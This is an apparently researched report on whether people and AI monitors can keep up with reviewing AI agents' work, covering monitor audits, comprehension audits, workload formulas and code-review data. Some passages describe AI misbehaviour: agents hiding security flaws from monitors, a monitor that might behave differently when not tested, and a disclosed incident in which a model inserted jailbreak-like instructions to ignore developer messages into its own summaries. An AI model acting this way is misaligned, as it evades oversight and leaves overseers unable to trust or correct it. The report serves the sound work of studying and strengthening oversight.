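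The advantage shrinks when the harm comes from flaws in the work itself. If an agent writes a program with a subtle security hole and doesn't mention it, finding the hole may take as much skill as making it. A weak monitor could read the transcript at length and see only ordinary programming. The chain of thought might expose the agent, but only if it accurately reflects what the model is doing.

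### What people achieved with an AI assistant in 2022

The last stage of the pipeline rests on the assumption that a person with an AI system's help can reach a better judgement than either would alone. Bowman and colleagues tested something close to this with a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more about a task than the participants but less than experts do. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers use expert answers only for marking.

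Ten hired participants, five for each task, answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

| | Exam questions | Story questions, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with assistant | 75% | 77% |
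| Four assisted people, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

The participants did well by cross-examining the assistant. On the story task, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and looked for it in the text. On the exam questions, they asked about facts and definitions first, or put each option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to see whether its answers stayed consistent. It would help to question a monitor's alerts in the same way, and an alert is easier to check if it points to the exact lines of the transcript that set it off.

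With the assistant, participants' average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, which was higher than their accuracy. Even when the group vote was at maximum confidence, 19% of the answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

Participants also worked under easier conditions than a reviewer would. They saw the right answer after every question, while a reviewer who clears an alert may never learn whether that was correct. The researchers also excluded the best performer in each group because both had beaten the model without help. This was reasonable, since such people don't fit the study's design, but it removed the participants whom the assistant was least likely to help.

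The biggest difference between Bowman's study and a monitoring pipeline is who chooses the material. Bowman's participants saw every question and decided what to ask, while a pipeline's reviewer sees only what the monitor selected, usually with its verdict attached. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which teams of people and AI did worse if the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had attempted the problem. An organisation could show reviewers the relevant part of the transcript before the verdict, though each case would take longer.

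The experiment supports the idea that people can judge a case better with AI help, but it doesn't show whether the right cases reach them. Newer work such as *Monitoring Monitorability* measures how well the AI reader does, but not how much a person gains from using it.

### Who checks the monitor

The main objection is that an AI reader needs oversight as much as the system it reads. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors are now the main oversight of AI companies' internal agents, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. An agent and a monitor with similar training may have similar blind spots.

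The monitor also reads text that the agent wrote, which could influence it. In one incident OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model put jailbreak-like instructions, the kind people use to get a model to break its rules, into 27 summaries of its own work. Some were directions to ignore messages from the developer. The summaries fed into the model's own later context, but a monitor reviewing the session would read them too. A second monitor could check the first, but someone would have to check that one as well.

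Defenders reply that people can audit the monitor without repeating its work. Reviewers label some transcripts as harmful or harmless, run the monitor on them, and compare its results with their labels. A few hundred transcripts take days to label, but the same set can test each new version of the monitor. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which people try to get past the system. Recorded incidents show whether the monitor would catch a known failure if it happened again, and audits of live traffic may reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate.

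This is a good answer for misconduct that people can recognise when they see it. But if an agent hides a flaw in a proof or a training program that the reviewers can't follow, they will label the session harmless, and the audit will score a monitor that makes the same mistake as correct. The audit then measures only whether the monitor agrees with people. Sandwiching experiments rely on experts to mark the answers at the end, so they can't be used for work that is beyond any expert.

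A labelled sample is also a poor guide to kinds of misconduct that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and people found out only by using it. OpenAI reported in March that its monitor had flagged every session that employees had independently reported, and others. That is only mildly encouraging, because employees report what they notice, and the most worrying cases are those where an agent tries not to be noticed.

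Larger samples don't help if the monitor is untrustworthy. A monitor that could tell a test from live traffic might do well on the test and still let problems through in live traffic. Results also go out of date as the agents change. Taylor and colleagues, who tested new models for AISI before release, found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company invested heavily in monitoring chains of thought and that this is becoming steadily less effective.

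monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims about its monitors. The first three are that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. OpenAI has agreed to a pilot. Evaluators can check the first claim against a list of deployments and test the second by staging attacks. The third is much harder, because a monitor that passes every staged test may still behave differently when no one is testing it.

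Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed".

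## The view that AI work should be limited to what people can understand

If neither people nor AI monitors can keep up with a system, its owner can slow it down. Supporters of a third approach want this to be the rule whenever AI produces more than people can properly check. They would cut the amount of AI work and keep the checks as thorough as before.

### Why the work should give way

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the problem as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the time that reviewers have. They can do the job properly only if

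V × L ≤ C

If a team's reviewers have 30 hours a week and need 45 minutes to check each AI-written report, they can check 40 reports. If the agents write 80, the team can leave half of them unread, spend about 22 minutes on each, or have the agents write only 40. The first two can happen without anyone deciding on them. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

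If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. A filter that permanently removed 95% of the load, as an AI monitor might, would delay it by 11.4 years, or by 4.3 if the load doubled every year. An organisation could keep tightening the filter, but the filter would miss more bad cases each time unless the monitor also improved. Naito concludes that institutions have to limit how fast the incoming work grows. The estimates of delay assume steady growth, which may not happen.

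### How relying on AI may weaken its overseers

The inequality takes reviewers' ability as given, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with AI agents gradually reduces that ability.

They attribute part of the problem to design. Someone using a coding agent has a job to finish, and is also supposed to approve the agent's actions, judge whether each one is safe, and remember how it fits into the plan. The evidence for these judgements is scattered across the agent's reasoning, its commands and the files it has changed, and some of it disappears as the agent works. After enough requests for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

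The other part concerns skill and builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the task and the less they know about what the system is doing. They then have to take over when it fails in an unusual way, which is when they need that skill and knowledge most. A programmer who has let agents write every database query for a year is in this position when one of them starts corrupting records.

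Some evidence suggests that this happens with today's AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on programmers learning a new software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. These findings suggest that people learn less when AI does the work. They are weaker evidence about how quickly experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

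Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training agents on users' approvals. Tired reviewers may approve whatever reads smoothly, and training would then favour confident plans that are easy to skim, making careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not report having observed it.

Their remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, planting errors to test whether reviewers notice, and having people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They don't propose a cap on volume. But many of the remedies take reviewers' time, so an organisation that adopted them would probably get through fewer decisions with the same staff.

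The EDPS makes a related case in its 2025 report, which collects mistaken assumptions about human oversight and gives an example of each. They include the beliefs that:

- a system will stay within the conditions it was built for (in 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal);
- a system will hand unusual cases to a person (Babylon Health's symptom checker, which Britain's health service used, failed to detect some serious conditions);
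- a decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice (police officers in Durham, England, frequently followed an algorithm's estimate of whether a suspect would reoffend);
- overseers have the power to change the outcome (when an algorithm adjusted British exam grades in 2020, the regulator's external advisers could not alter how it was applied);
- people and machines work better together (pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override software that pushed the plane's nose down, which contributed to two fatal crashes).

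On the first of these, the EDPS says that operators need to know a system's limits and that the system also needs safeguards to stop it from operating beyond its intended function. This supports limits on what a system may do, but the EDPS doesn't extend the point to how much work the system may produce.

### How a comprehension audit works

Leading AI companies report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. *Comprehension Audits*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, argues that these companies should have to prove that their staff understand the research they approve, and should stop building on research their staff don't understand.

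Each audit covers one contribution, such as a change to how the company trains a model, or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did. The auditors study the code and the experiments to prepare their questions, but they grade only the team's understanding.

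The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a fall in the number of review comments. The team first hears of the audit when the auditors schedule a meeting, at short notice so that nobody has time to catch up. The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during the work. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to answer questions. They must say if they learned something only after the work was finished, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

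The team must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the process it followed, and know the findings well. It doesn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. At least one person must be able to answer each important question. A poor scientific judgement doesn't count against the team if its members understand what they did.

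The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for the team to close a gap in its understanding of a less important area. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, loses permission to release its work and has to withdraw affected releases. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal, and a team that doesn't attend the audit faces the same restrictions as one that fails. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to hide what they don't know.

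Earlier proposals for pausing AI development set other triggers, such as dangerous capabilities or signs of misalignment, whereas a comprehension audit could stop a project even if its model had passed every safety test.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share p of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that auditors find at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

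| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore almost certainly reveal a widespread problem, if auditors can recognise a failure. But at a company with thousands of contributions, the audits would leave nearly all of the work unexamined. They can show that understanding is declining, and may encourage teams to keep up with their own work, but they can't stop every piece of work that nobody understands.

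Bodkin and colleagues argue that reviewers' attention is already slipping, based on public code from 224 organisations. Compared with early 2024, reviewers in mid-2026 made 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on changes with traces of AI use, and 54% fewer on other changes. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Someone other than the author still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI use, even though reviewers commented less. Part of the decline in comments could be harmless, for example if AI tools fix mistakes before a person sees the code.

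No AI developer has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. The pilot could show whether the grading is consistent, but not whether a company would stop work after failing an audit, because a failure in the pilot would not oblige it to pause anything. A team could also pass an audit by clearly explaining how it believes its code works, while missing a flaw that an agent had hidden there.

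### Whether the volume problem has a literature

There is published work on how people can oversee AI output in such quantities, although Bodkin and colleagues say they know of none. Naito's paper, which came out before theirs, is almost entirely about this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review, and suggests ways to prevent it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents the difficulties software developers have in overseeing agents and the shortcuts the developers take.

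The claim is easier to defend if it refers only to AI research. There also seems to be little evidence about what works. Naito relies on a simulation with assumed figures, and Reid and colleagues offer measures without testing them.

### Fewer agents, slower agents or weaker ones

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of a small group of agents, perhaps fewer than ten, and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. Inspectors could easily check whether developers follow such a rule. But the number of agents is a poor guide to how much review is needed, because ten agents that each write one report a day need less checking than a single agent that changes hundreds of files.

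Reid and colleagues suggest basing the limit on reviewers' workload, with a maximum per person for each level of risk. The organisation would track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on them, how often they overrule the system and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeded the maximum, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This proposal comes closest to the principle that review should take priority over work, although managers may be tempted to raise the maximum whenever a deadline approaches.

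The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) lists mandatory review delays, rate limits and approval by several people among the common proposals, but leaves open whether they solve the problem. A delay helps only if someone uses it to examine the case. Requiring a second approval doubles the reviewers' work, so it can worsen an overload unless the organisation also reduces the number of cases.

Narrower permissions reduce the number of decisions that need review. If an agent can't send email, nobody has to check its messages before they go out. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, recommends giving users practical ways to constrain agents before they start work, and Reid and colleagues advise asking first whether a task needs an autonomous agent. Permissions don't help when the harm comes from work the agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent that can only read files can still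 write a misleading summary of them.

### Limiting the flow without judging the content

A company can slow its own agents, but a patent office, court or journal can't control how much AI-assisted work people send in. If these institutions read every submission to decide which ones deserve review, they use up the time they are trying to save. Naito therefore proposes rules based on features that a program can count.

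The first part of the design is a score. For a patent application, the office divides the numbers of claims, pages and cited references by the medians for past applications, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the three results, which it can also weight differently. An application with twice the median on all three counts scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The second part is a cap on reviewers' time, such as 100 hours a week, with unfinished work carried over.

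Submissions that score above a threshold, or exceed the applicant's allowance, can still enter the queue, but the applicant must give up some of their own time for each one. In Naito's illustration, the applicant waits at an office for two hours times the ratio of the score to the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the application above would require a 16-hour wait. Naito doesn't recommend this version, which would be hardest on disabled people and those in remote regions, and uses it only to show that such a rule is possible.

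Institutions already use simpler limits on the volume of work they receive. The preprint server arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month in 2026. After the European Patent Office introduced new fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims. The US Patent and Trademark Office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 but rescinded it in 2009 after a court challenge.

In Naito's simulations, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, most runs showed no advantage. Even with the design, half of the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the median run, compared with 82% without it. The cap would keep reviews thorough, but many applicants would wait longer or be turned away.

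### Whether police can save time and still check everything

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that organisations often can't both save time with general-purpose AI and get the benefit of full review. With a narrow tool, such as one that scores whether two photographs show the same face, an officer weighs the score against everything else they know about the case rather than repeating the tool's work.

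A language model that summarises a case file is doing analysis that the officer would otherwise do. To find out whether the summary leaves out something important, the officer has to read the file, and after that they no longer need the summary. In such cases, the organisation saves time only to the extent that it checks the summaries less thoroughly.

Checking all of an AI's work does not always cancel the time saved, because checking is often quicker than doing the work. If an officer needs 60 minutes to write a summary and 20 minutes to check one, the officer can check every summary and still get through three times as many, however fast the model writes. Full review therefore limits the gain to the time it takes to do the work divided by the time it takes to check it. Relins and Birks describe the case in which the two times are the same and the gain disappears.

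Quick checks also miss things. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with five minutes and a chat assistant answered fewer story questions correctly than readers without a time limit. Those participants looked up quotations, which is a good way to catch invented facts but is less useful for catching omissions, because there is nothing to look up.

Intermediate steps could let people oversee more AI work if they made checking faster, for example by linking each sentence of a summary to a line in the file. Relins and Birks expect little from a model's own explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. They recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where they can build them, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for specific policing tasks. They base these views on earlier research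 and did not run an experiment with officers.

### What limits would cost

Limiting AI work to what people can understand would mean losing some of its benefits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main advantage of agents, their ability to work on their own. Under Davenport's rule, OpenAI could not have set about 10,000 agents to work on a long-standing mathematics problem, as it did in 2026. Naito would avoid some of this loss by exempting fields where a machine can check the results, which would cover formal proofs. The loss is harder to avoid in a benefits office with a backlog, where only people can judge the decisions and every week of delay harms applicants.

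AI may also make fewer mistakes than people, in which case light review might be acceptable. Naito replies that the total number of serious errors is what matters. If the error rate halves while the volume of work triples, the number of errors rises by half. This is a good reply when AI does work that would not otherwise be done. But if AI takes over a fixed number of decisions and makes fewer mistakes, insisting on full review could leave more of those decisions to people, who make more mistakes.

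Competition is a more serious obstacle for AI research. Without a common rule, a company that paused after a failed audit would lose time while its rivals carried on. Bodkin and colleagues accept that companies may weaken the audits to stay ahead, and think the strongest protection would be a legal requirement for every company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic wants governments to make this compulsory. Neither has agreed to let evaluators test how well its staff understand their work.

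Organisations could avoid much of the burden by matching review to the stakes. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk actions that can be undone, and send unfamiliar, irreversible or high-impact ones to people. Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on how an output is later used. A routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection, and many minor uses can together change what a police force knows.

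Their objection applies more to information than to actions. If a file has a backup, an organisation knows in advance that it can reverse an agent's decision to delete the file. But it can't tell how much a summary will matter unless it restricts who may use the summary and for what.

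## How many decisions there are and how long review takes

Whether an organisation needs limits like these depends on how many decisions people would have to review and how long each review takes. AI companies publish many figures about how much their systems do, but few are counts of decisions.

### Tokens, messages, actions and decisions

Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear old files off a shared drive. The request is one message, and the work that follows is one session. The agent might write 20,000 tokens of reasoning and take 40 actions, each a single command. Most of these commands only list what is in a folder. Perhaps two need a person's judgement because they delete something or change who has access, though someone could review all 40 as separate decisions.

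Token counts roughly measure how much there is to read, and action counts measure how often someone could have stopped the agent. The number of decisions that need review depends on the organisation's rules.

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, 2026). In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The measure covers only interactive sessions that employees started themselves, and it assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. It adds together the hours of subagents, which an agent starts to work in parallel, so five subagents working for an hour count as five hours. An hour of agent work may contain one important decision or a hundred, so the ratio can't be converted into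 a number of reviews.

Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from 235,000 people, but this is a sample and doesn't show the total number of sessions. OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of sessions in five months, which is closer to a total. Twenty million would be about 130,000 a day.

Patent application numbers are closer to a count of decisions, because an examiner is responsible for each grant or refusal. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, an increase of roughly 52,000. Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. However, the surge is based on a single month's figures, and some applications never reach an examiner.

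### How many people a given volume needs

The load formula turns volume into staff:

people needed = decisions × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per person

If people spend 30 seconds reviewing each of one million decisions a day, the work takes about 8,333 hours a day. At six productive hours per person, that requires about 1,390 reviewers on duty each day. An organisation that runs every day of the year, with staff who each work 220 days, would have to employ about 2,300.

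Thirty seconds might be enough to review the six concepts in the email filter. A 10,000-token chain of thought is about 7,500 words, which takes just over 31 minutes to read at 238 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult. Translated activations would take even longer to read.

| Work to review | Decisions or sessions a day | Share reviewed | Minutes each | People on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
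| Emails with six concepts | 1,000,000 | all | 0.5 | 1,390 |
| The same emails | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Chains of thought of 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | all | 31.5 | 87,500 |
| The same chains of thought | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 31.5 | 88 |
| OpenAI's sessions, if there were 20 million in 150 days | 133,000 | all | 31.5 | 11,700 |
| The 1,000 or so sessions that OpenAI's monitor flagged | 7 | all | 60 | 1 |

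The minutes in the last two rows are assumptions. Even if they are wrong by a factor of five, OpenAI could easily staff a review of flagged sessions but could hardly staff a review of all sessions. Reviewing a smaller share of cases saves far more work than reading faster plausibly could, but the result then depends on how the organisation picks the cases.

The patent surge shows that even a modest number of items can be too many to review. If each application took an examiner ten hours, the extra 52,000 in one month would take 520,000 hours. An examiner who does six hours of productive work a day, 220 days a year, works 1,320 hours, so the extra applications would occupy almost 400 examiners for a year.

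The formula gives the minimum, because it uses averages and work doesn't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average time from arrival to completion is

minutes per review ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

A 30-minute review then takes an average of two and a half hours, including the wait, if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and ten hours at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. Large teams have shorter waits because someone is more likely to be free, but they also need spare time. Without it, an agent that needs approval may wait much longer than the review itself takes.

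### What reading time leaves out

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their own agents wrote in a week, at 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

- marketing and communications, 12 hours;
- legal, policy and trust, 26 hours;
- finance and accounting, 43 hours;
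- engineering and research, 424 hours.

The last figure corresponds to about 6.4 million words. To keep up with one engineer, 14 people would each have to read for six hours a day, five days a week.

Nobody needs to read all of the output, because some of it is discarded drafts and automated tests can check much of the code. But most people read code or dense technical reasoning more slowly than 250 words a minute, which is a speed for ordinary prose.

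Reading is also only part of a review, which Naito divides into triage, judgment and response. In triage, the reviewer works out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, and so which standard applies. Judgment means evaluating the passage by that standard, and response means acting on the result, for instance by drafting a reasoned refusal. Naito expects better AI to reduce mainly the effort of judgment, partly because reviewers check less when errors are rare. A more accurate system may even create more work at the response stage, since people have to act on more of its output. Nobody has measured these effects.

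A thorough review can take days. The pilot proposed in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* works out at about 45 hours of auditors' time per audit, 5,400 times as long as a 30-second check. Any estimate of how many reviewers an organisation needs therefore depends as much on how thorough it wants the reviews to be as on how much its AI systems do.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

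Code review is the best-documented case. Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reads before the change is merged into the software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

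| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

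The company reached its target in the tenth month. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers whose use hadn't changed, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of the tools. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time in early 2026, and it's not possible to tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

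The percentages seem to have fallen because the number of pull requests grew faster than the number of reviewers, not because each person did less careful review. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Meanwhile, the number without a human comment rose from 61 to about 245, and the number that no person reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99. These figures are rough, since the shares and the volumes may not have exactly the same starting point.

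The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled while the changes grew longer, so each change probably received less attention. Some of these approvals may still have followed a careful reading that found nothing to comment on.

He and colleagues measured how long pull requests took to merge, but not how many minutes people spent on them. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth originally took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner because it sent fewer changes through careful review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. All these times include nights and weekends, so they can show that a queue is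 growing but not provide the "minutes per review" in the formula.

This company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so others may see a smaller rise in volume. But reviewers elsewhere are also under strain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, who described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up, although that may be because the most overloaded teams adopt it soonest. One company, StrongDM, has abandoned human code review and forbids it in the instructions it gives its agents.

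### Why a steady share of reverts proves little

Developers can revert a bad change by submitting another pull request that undoes it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and a developer's own share did not rise after they started using AI. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the company had tripled its output by shipping code that obviously didn't work, developers would have had to revert a lot of it.

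It is much weaker evidence that review still works, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it. Naito writes p for the chance that an output contains an error and d for the chance that someone detects it. With V outputs, the organisation detects V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d).

In an invented example, suppose 5% of 1,000 changes are faulty and people eventually notice 80% of the faults. They revert 40 changes, or 4% of the total, and miss 10. Now suppose the volume rises to 3,100 changes and people notice only 40% of the faults because they know the code less well. Of 155 faulty changes, they revert 62 and miss 93. The share of changes they revert has halved, while the number of faults in use is about nine times as high.

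Developers may also repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have dealt with old faults that developers finally had time for, or with new ones from AI-written code. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data from the company that could distinguish the two. They found no sign that developers followed their AI-written changes with additional fixes within two weeks, but they describe this check as coarse. A security hole or a tangled design can also take far longer than that to cause problems.

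Alternatively, the comments reviewers used to write may rarely have caught the kind of fault that leads to a revert, so the company may have lost little by doing without them. The steady share fits this explanation as well as it fits a growing number of hidden faults.

Anthropic's data have the same limitation. Anthropic compared code written by agents with code written by people, matching the person, the month and the part of the codebase. PyTorchKR reports no difference in how much of it was later deleted or reverted. Despite the careful matching, employees may have kept the hardest changes for themselves. Both measures also depend on someone noticing a problem.

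Software is also an unusually favourable case for oversight. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can test code and that its errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to assess the output. A wrongly refused benefit may never be discovered if the applicant doesn't appeal, so a low rate of reversals would be even less reassuring for benefit decisions than for software.

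### How much of Anthropic's agent work is managing other agents

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions that went to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The rise took six months, according to *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (Neely, 2026).

The 22% figure comes from an automated classifier that labeled 2,000 one-line summaries of chats as meta-work or not, so it doesn't measure how much of their time employees spend checking AI. Meta-work includes planning and reviewing for other agents and building dashboards to monitor them, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting how a team works. It includes sessions in which Claude reviews another agent's code, even if a person reads only the conclusion, but not cases where an engineer reads a pull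 request without opening Claude.

The increase is too large to be explained by chance in which chats were sampled, although the classifier could have misjudged some of them. It shows that coordinating agents has become a bigger part of what people use Claude for, with the infrastructure group highest at 29%. We can't tell from this whether review is keeping up, because time spent building a good dashboard may save many hours of reading later. The same 22% could come from a company with more output than it can review or from one that is learning to handle it.

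The study's figure that agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input also needs careful reading. Neely observes that the waiting time includes hours when a person has gone home for the night, which makes that person look like a bottleneck. In interviews with staff, one engineer complained that agents ask for help with the same urgency whether the matter is trivial or serious, like one child who needs a juice box opened and another who has cut a finger. Reviewers then have to work out which requests deserve attention before they can begin any review.

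### Measurements that would show whether review is falling behind

These figures don't show whether people are reviewing AI work less well than they used to. To find out, an organisation would need to count the decisions its rules require a person to review and measure the share that a person actually opened. It would also need to know how many active minutes reviewers spent on each, adjusted for length and difficulty, and how long the remaining cases have been waiting.

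When reviews get shorter, reviewers may be skimming, or a better display may be helping them find the important line sooner. The number of errors they catch shows which is happening. If they spend less time per review and still catch as many errors planted to test them as before, their capacity has grown. If they spend less time and catch fewer planted errors as the volume rises, review is falling behind, even when every case is signed and the queue is empty.

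An organisation would need about 290 planted errors in each period it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is practical for a company with thousands of reviews a month, but an office with fifty reviews a week could detect only a much larger decline.

Planted errors test only the kinds of fault that people think to plant. The proposal by Chan and colleagues, described in *Comprehension Audits*, would also have companies trace real defects back after they are discovered, recording how severe each was, how long it went unnoticed, and how much human and automated review it had received. The results would arrive late, but they could show whether changes that skipped human review cause more than their share of serious failures, which He and colleagues could not test with reverts alone.

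OpenAI already reports how often people had to intervene in agent tasks of different lengths, and Anthropic reports on its ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do. *Comprehension Audits* argues that intervention figures don't show whether the person who intervened understood the code or only saw that the result was wrong. Neither company has named a level at which its figures would lead it to slow down.

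## Whether people catch errors when they can see the steps

In small laboratory versions of the planted-error test, researchers varied how much of the AI system's working people could see. Seeing the steps sometimes helped, but in most experiments people who could see them still missed between a third and two-thirds of the errors.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on 705 people. Of these, 363 sorted emails and 342 decided whether birds in photographs were Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. The bird model also used six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Everyone judged ten items, of which the model had classified eight correctly and two incorrectly. Participants didn't learn whether their answers were right, but the five most accurate in each group earned a £5 bonus.

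| What participants saw | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts scored only two or three points higher than the 80% they would have scored by copying the model's label every time.

With emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than no help, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The three didn't differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, only the two concept displays were significantly better than no help. They didn't differ significantly from the label alone, so the results don't establish that concepts beat labels on sparrows.

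The emails the model got wrong matter most for oversight. On those, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.047). The model got only two emails in ten wrong, so this 13-point gain adds less than three points to the overall score. Bogani and colleagues report no such advantage for the group that could also edit the concepts. This is odd because both groups saw the same boxes, and it is a reason to treat the 68% with caution.

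The significant gains in the sparrow task were on birds the model got right. People identified 74% of those birds without help, 85% with the label, and about 90% with concepts. No group did significantly better than another on the birds the model got wrong. The evidence that visible concepts help people catch a model's errors therefore comes mainly from one comparison in one task.

### Many people never used the correction tools

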